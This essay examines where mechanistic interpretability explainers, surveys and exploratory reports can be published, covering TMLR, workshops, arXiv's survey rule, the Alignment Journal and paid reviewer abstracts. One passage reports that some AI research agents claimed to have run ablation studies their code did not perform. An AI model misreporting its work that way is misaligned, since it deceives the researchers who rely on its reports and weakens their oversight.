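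An explainer accepted to the 2025 workshop would have had a good audience, since more than 600 people attended, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The 2024 and 2026 workshops were non-archival, so acceptance does not count as formal publication and authors can still publish the same work elsewhere. Acceptance is less valuable on a CV as a result. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on making AI act in line with human values, complain that workshops "do not provide formal publications for career progression".

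### Transactions on Machine Learning Research

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published two of the three large interpretability reviews, and its rules are unusually favorable to explanatory work. According to its *Acceptance Criteria*, acceptance depends on whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and could understand them from the paper. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". They tell reviewers not to reject a method for lack of novelty, and to assume that a paper is interesting if they are unsure.

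An explainer with no experiments could still have trouble getting accepted, because the editors ask for "findings". They give the example of a student report that reruns a published experiment. The students may learn something from it, but the editors could reject it if it has no general lesson for other researchers. A systematic study of when the published method works could be accepted. By the same reasoning, an explainer would probably need to give experienced readers something they could not easily get from the original papers, such as a connection between two methods or a correction to a common misunderstanding.

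TMLR's editors have also made clear writing more prominent by mentioning it in the question about readers' interest. A 2022 copy of the *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* listed unclear writing as a reason for rejection but did not mention clarity in that question. If reviewers enforce the change, researchers will have to explain their new results properly, which will prevent some research debt. The change does nothing for people who explain results that others have already published but explained badly.

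TMLR accepts surveys more explicitly. Its 2022 list of what it publishes did not mention them, although a survey could already win a special certification. The current guidelines include surveys, and in TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* the editors ask for surveys that draw new connections, identify trends or raise open problems.

A TMLR action editor, who manages a paper's review, can nominate an "exceptionally thorough or insightful" survey for the Survey Certification, and at least one editor-in-chief must approve the nomination. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 of these certifications in 2024 and 14 in 2023. The journal published over 908 papers in 2024 and 550 in 2023, so about 3 percent of its papers received the certification each year. These figures cover all of machine learning, and a survey's chance of certification can't be calculated from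 them without the number of surveys accepted. Some accepted surveys don't receive it. TMLR's *Accepted papers* for August 2026 lists a survey of linear attention with the certification and a survey of discrete diffusion models without it.

TMLR has no equivalent certification for tutorials or explainers. Its Featured Certification is for contributions that are "novel, clearly explained, and well supported", so novelty helps a paper earn this certification even though it isn't required for acceptance. One featured paper from August 2026 reports research on how to find circuits. Featured papers can also be presented at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three of the field's leading conferences. A Survey Certification does not carry this right, although reviewers can separately recommend any suitable paper for a conference. This difference is substantial because machine learning researchers compete mainly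 for conference places.

Oderinwale proposed labeling research by type so that institutions would compare distillations with other distillations rather than with papers on new methods. TMLR's Survey Certification does roughly this for surveys. TMLR has no equivalent for explainers, so a good explainer has to compete for honors with new results.

TMLR now has some of what Distill's founders wanted. Cho and colleagues explain that some universities count a paper only if databases such as Scopus list the journal, and Scopus approved TMLR in January 2025. In November 2025, TMLR introduced a web format for papers with interactive figures and videos, so researchers can now submit Distill-style articles to a mainstream refereed journal.

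Since 2022, ICLR has run a blogpost track that is closer to a venue for explainers alone. Its posts discuss research already published elsewhere, normally to explain other people's work. Accepted posts appear on the track's website after review.

### arXiv's practice on surveys

Many AI researchers first see new papers on arXiv, a repository where authors usually post their work before peer review. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* announced a stricter practice for arXiv's computer science section. Authors may now submit a review article or position paper only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted it. They must provide proof, and according to the technology news site 404 Media, arXiv's staff warned that they would probably reject papers without it.

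arXiv's staff presented this as firmer enforcement of an old rule. They had accepted review articles only occasionally, when the subject was of academic interest and the author was a known researcher. Then the section began receiving hundreds of them a month. Language models had made such papers "relatively easy to churn out on demand", and the staff described many as "little more than annotated bibliographies", though they did not say how many were machine-written. Moderators want to spend their time on new research and cannot read hundreds of review articles closely, so they now rely on peer review done elsewhere.

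This also delays good surveys. Sharkey and colleagues' review circulated as a preprint for eight months before TMLR published it, and the new practice would have prevented that on arXiv. In 2024, TMLR took a median of 113 days to decide on a long paper. During that time the submission is public but anonymous, so other researchers can use the survey while its authors get no visible credit. The delay of nearly four months also makes a survey less useful, because in this field a survey can miss an important result by a month.

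One objection is that the burden falls hardest on people early in their careers. Established researchers can put a survey on their employer's website and expect colleagues to read it. Students depend more on arXiv to find readers, and may need a public paper before a job or grant deadline. Peer review is also uncertain. TMLR accepted 51 percent of its 2024 submissions, when the total includes papers that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review.

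However, the earlier practice was not clearly better for students. If moderators made exceptions mainly for known researchers, unknown students were already at a disadvantage. A journal that hides authors' names from reviewers at least gives those students a way to qualify. The new process is fairer in principle but slower, and how much it hurts students depends on how often arXiv used to accept their surveys.

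arXiv's announcement concerns reviews and position papers, and it is unclear whether an explainer, such as a tutorial on one method, counts as either. But arXiv's staff were especially worried about papers with no new results, so a moderator could easily class a tutorial as a review. Acceptance at a non-archival workshop probably wouldn't help, since the staff ask for acceptance at a journal or conference.

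### What cheap machine-written summaries change

The evidence on the quality of machine-written explanations is mixed and mostly indirect. Editors have a low opinion of the worst ones. Besides arXiv's complaint, TMLR's editors state that a paper fully generated by AI, with little or no human involvement, is unlikely to meet their standard of interest and clarity "at least with current AI systems". These judgments concern papers submitted for publication, where authors have a reason to produce large numbers with little effort. They are weaker evidence about the summary a careful reader might get by asking a good model about one difficult paper.

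The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, presents MechEvalAgent, a framework for checking interpretability research done by AI agents. The framework tests whether the work followed its plan, whether the experiments can be rerun and whether the findings extend to new cases. Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies (tests that disable part of a model) when the code showed otherwise. A similar mistake in a summary would be particularly harmful, because people read summaries to avoid checking the original.

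Machines do better when someone can test what they write, as Tigges and colleagues did with their AI agents' descriptions of neurons. It is harder to test whether an explanation has helped a person understand an idea. Machine-written reviews have also improved. The founders of the Alignment Journal report that researchers generally consider critiques from Refine, a specialized reviewing service, much better than those from standard chatbots. Each Refine critique takes about 30 minutes and costs $30 to $50.

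Machine summaries could reduce the value of careful writing. In the invented example from the first section, 30 extra hours of writing cut each reader's time from 3 hours to 1.5, which was worthwhile with more than 20 readers. If a machine summary let people understand the quick version in 2 hours, careful writing would save each reader only half an hour and would need more than 60 readers to be worthwhile.

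Now suppose one summary in ten contains a mistake that leads to 10 hours of misdirected work. The average time spent using a summary rises from 2 hours to 3, the same as reading the quick version directly, and the threshold for careful writing goes back to 20. The remaining value of human distillation therefore depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong and how much time its mistakes waste. As models improve, routine compression of a single paper is likely to lose value first. Explanations that reorganize a subject may keep their value longer. They require noticing that two groups have been studying the same thing, or that a familiar claim has weaker support than people think, which models may also learn to do.

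Because text is now easy to generate, a survey is also a weaker credential, even if the best surveys are as useful as before. A long, orderly paper with hundreds of references used to be decent evidence that its author had read them. Editors now need other evidence, and even conscientious authors have to supply it.

### The Alignment Journal's criteria

The Alignment Journal announced its editors and scope in 2026, when it was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The editors judge a paper mainly by whether it is correct, offers insight into intelligent systems, and is valuable to read. They do not necessarily require scientific novelty "in the traditional strict sense", and they promise to accept "insightful translational and synthesis work" that meets all three criteria.

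The bar for value is much higher than TMLR's. The editors want each paper to be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. An excellent explainer might pass, because the best introduction to a method can easily be the most valuable reading for someone about to use it. The editors also say that potential usefulness to someone at some time is not enough, which would rule out a merely competent explainer.

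They also list common reasons for desk rejection, which is when an editor declines a paper without sending it to reviewers. These include surveys "without deep synthesis" and interpretability papers that report findings about a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish". Both follow from a more general requirement that a paper's main claim should still matter if one deletes any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong" can satisfy this, and experiments are welcome if they support or test such a claim.

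Some of the work already discussed would easily fit the editors' criteria. Geiger and colleagues' account of causal abstraction is a formal framework, and Sutter and colleagues proved a theorem about its limits. The 2023 study of how GPT-2 identifies who receives an object would fit less easily, because its main result concerns one behavior of one model. Cammarata's case against superposition fits in part. Its audit of neurons in a single language model looks like the kind of report the editors reject, but its retraining of an image network across a wide range of sizes tests a general hypothesis, and the editors say they want refutations of published results.

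The policy makes sense for a journal that wants its papers to outlast the models they study. But the dispute over superposition also depended on detailed reports about particular networks, and researchers often do not know what formal claim a finding supports until several people have examined it. If more journals adopted the policy, exploratory interpretability research would rely even more on workshops and company websites.

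"Deep synthesis" is open to interpretation. The term clearly covers causal abstraction but not an annotated reading list. A survey that organizes the literature and proposes definitions would fall in between, and it would have to persuade the editors that readers learn something from the organization itself.

The Alignment Journal requires authors to post a preprint on arXiv or a similar repository before submission, but arXiv no longer accepts unreviewed surveys in computer science. The editors therefore exempt types of paper that the relevant repository does not permit, provided the author explains this when submitting.

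Some researchers want a different system for work that fits none of these venues. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a 2026 position paper, describes two studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. The paper proposes a shared reviewing platform for negative results, replications, critiques and partial findings, where researchers could comment and make revisions at any time. Exploratory reports would suit such a platform well. If it also accepted explainers, researchers could correct old ones there, such as Nanda's glossary, though they would still need the time and a reason to do so.

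### Reviewer abstracts as paid distillation

The Alignment Journal plans to publish two abstracts with each paper, one by the authors and one by a reviewer. The founders think peer review wastes expert effort when readers learn only that the paper was accepted. The reviewer's abstract should explain what the paper contains, how it relates to earlier work, what its weaknesses are and who would benefit from reading it. Authors do not have to endorse it, but they can ask for changes and may withdraw the paper if they cannot agree on the wording.

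The founders tried this with the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of AI alignment. They suggested a length of 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe specific deficiencies instead of giving an overall verdict. One paper, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, is about which wide neural networks with random weights behave like random functions. In their own abstract, Dunbar and Aaronson call their networks a promising candidate for a conjecture about the limits of interpretability, but they do not state the conjecture.

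An anonymous reviewer explained the paper more plainly. Its conjecture is that if such a network has the rare property that no input makes all its outputs negative, there must be a concise structural explanation for this. The reviewer also relayed the paper's argument that a full mechanistic explanation of a network should account for surprising properties of this kind, and described the main theorem as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. A reader outside the specialty learns more from this review than from the abstract about what the paper means and how new it is.

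The other two published examples are similarly frank. Daniel Herrmann, reviewing a paper on decision theory, warned that readers expecting new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic, and explained that the paper's contribution is conceptual clarification. Rif A. Saurous, writing about a paper on how AI abilities grow with model size, pointed out that nothing in the paper's mathematical model learns. Authors seldom put such remarks in their own abstracts, and a machine summary that relies on the authors' account may leave them out too.

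ODYSSEY offered one reviewer per accepted paper $100 to write the abstract, on top of $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one. The founders estimated the total cost at about $850 per paper. They had worried about conflict between authors and reviewers but saw very little. When they described the trial, they had not yet sent the payments or asked participants for their views on them, so there was no evidence on whether the money improved the abstracts.

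For the journal itself, the founders have suggested paying $300 per abstract. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, with that sum doubled if the review is excellent, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A reviewer who delivered an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early would earn $1,200, or $1,500 with the abstract.

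This is small-scale paid distillation. At $100, a reviewer who needs two hours earns $50 an hour, while someone who spent 100 hours on a Distill-style article would earn $1 an hour. The low payment works because the reviewer has already read the paper closely, which is the hard part. If the abstract takes two hours to write and saves each reader five minutes, 24 readers together save as much time as it took to write.

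The arrangement also gives credit for work that usually stays hidden, as the editing at Distill did. Reviewers can sign their abstracts, as Herrmann and Saurous did. Still, readers who learn from a reviewer abstract will presumably cite the paper and not the reviewer. The scheme also covers only newly accepted papers, so it doesn't help with older ideas that nobody ever explained well.

### Three manuscripts at each venue

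The table applies each venue's written rules to three hypothetical manuscripts: a clear explanation of sparse autoencoders with worked examples but no new experiment, a survey of all of mechanistic interpretability, and an exploratory report on what its authors found inside a single language model. Editors and reviewers could decide otherwise.

| Venue | Explainer | Broad survey | Exploratory report |
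|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 workshop | Invited by name, but judged partly on novelty | Allowed if it advances the field; 8 pages at most | Invited by name |
| NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026 workshops | Possible if the authors can show it furthers the field | Possible on the same basis; 9 pages at most in 2025 | Within scope |
| TMLR | Possible if experienced readers would learn from it | Yes, preferably with new connections or open problems | Yes, if the evidence supports the claims |
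| ICLR blogpost track | Yes, if it discusses published research | Possible, but too broad for most posts | Poor fit, unless it re-examines published work |
| arXiv computer science | Uncertain; a moderator may treat it as a review | Only after acceptance and peer review elsewhere | Yes, as ordinary research |
| Alignment Journal | Only if it offers real insight and high value | Desk rejection unless the synthesis is deep | Desk rejection unless it makes a formal claim |

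Explainers can be published at every venue, but rarely have a prize or certification of their own. Surveys face tighter restrictions at arXiv and the Alignment Journal, but they are the only one of the three formats with an honor designed for them, the Survey Certification. Almost every venue except the Alignment Journal readily accepts exploratory reports, which can also compete for the prizes and certifications given to new findings.

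An author could present the explainer at a non-archival workshop and then submit the same work to TMLR, whose 2022 policies allow this. A decision would take 97 days at the 2024 median for short papers. If TMLR accepted the explainer, the author would have a refereed publication in an indexed journal and could post it on arXiv with proof of peer review, which is more than most explainers could expect in 2017. A new result of the same length could take the same route, but it could go on arXiv on the first day and would have a better chance of a Featured Certification and the conference presentation that comes with it.
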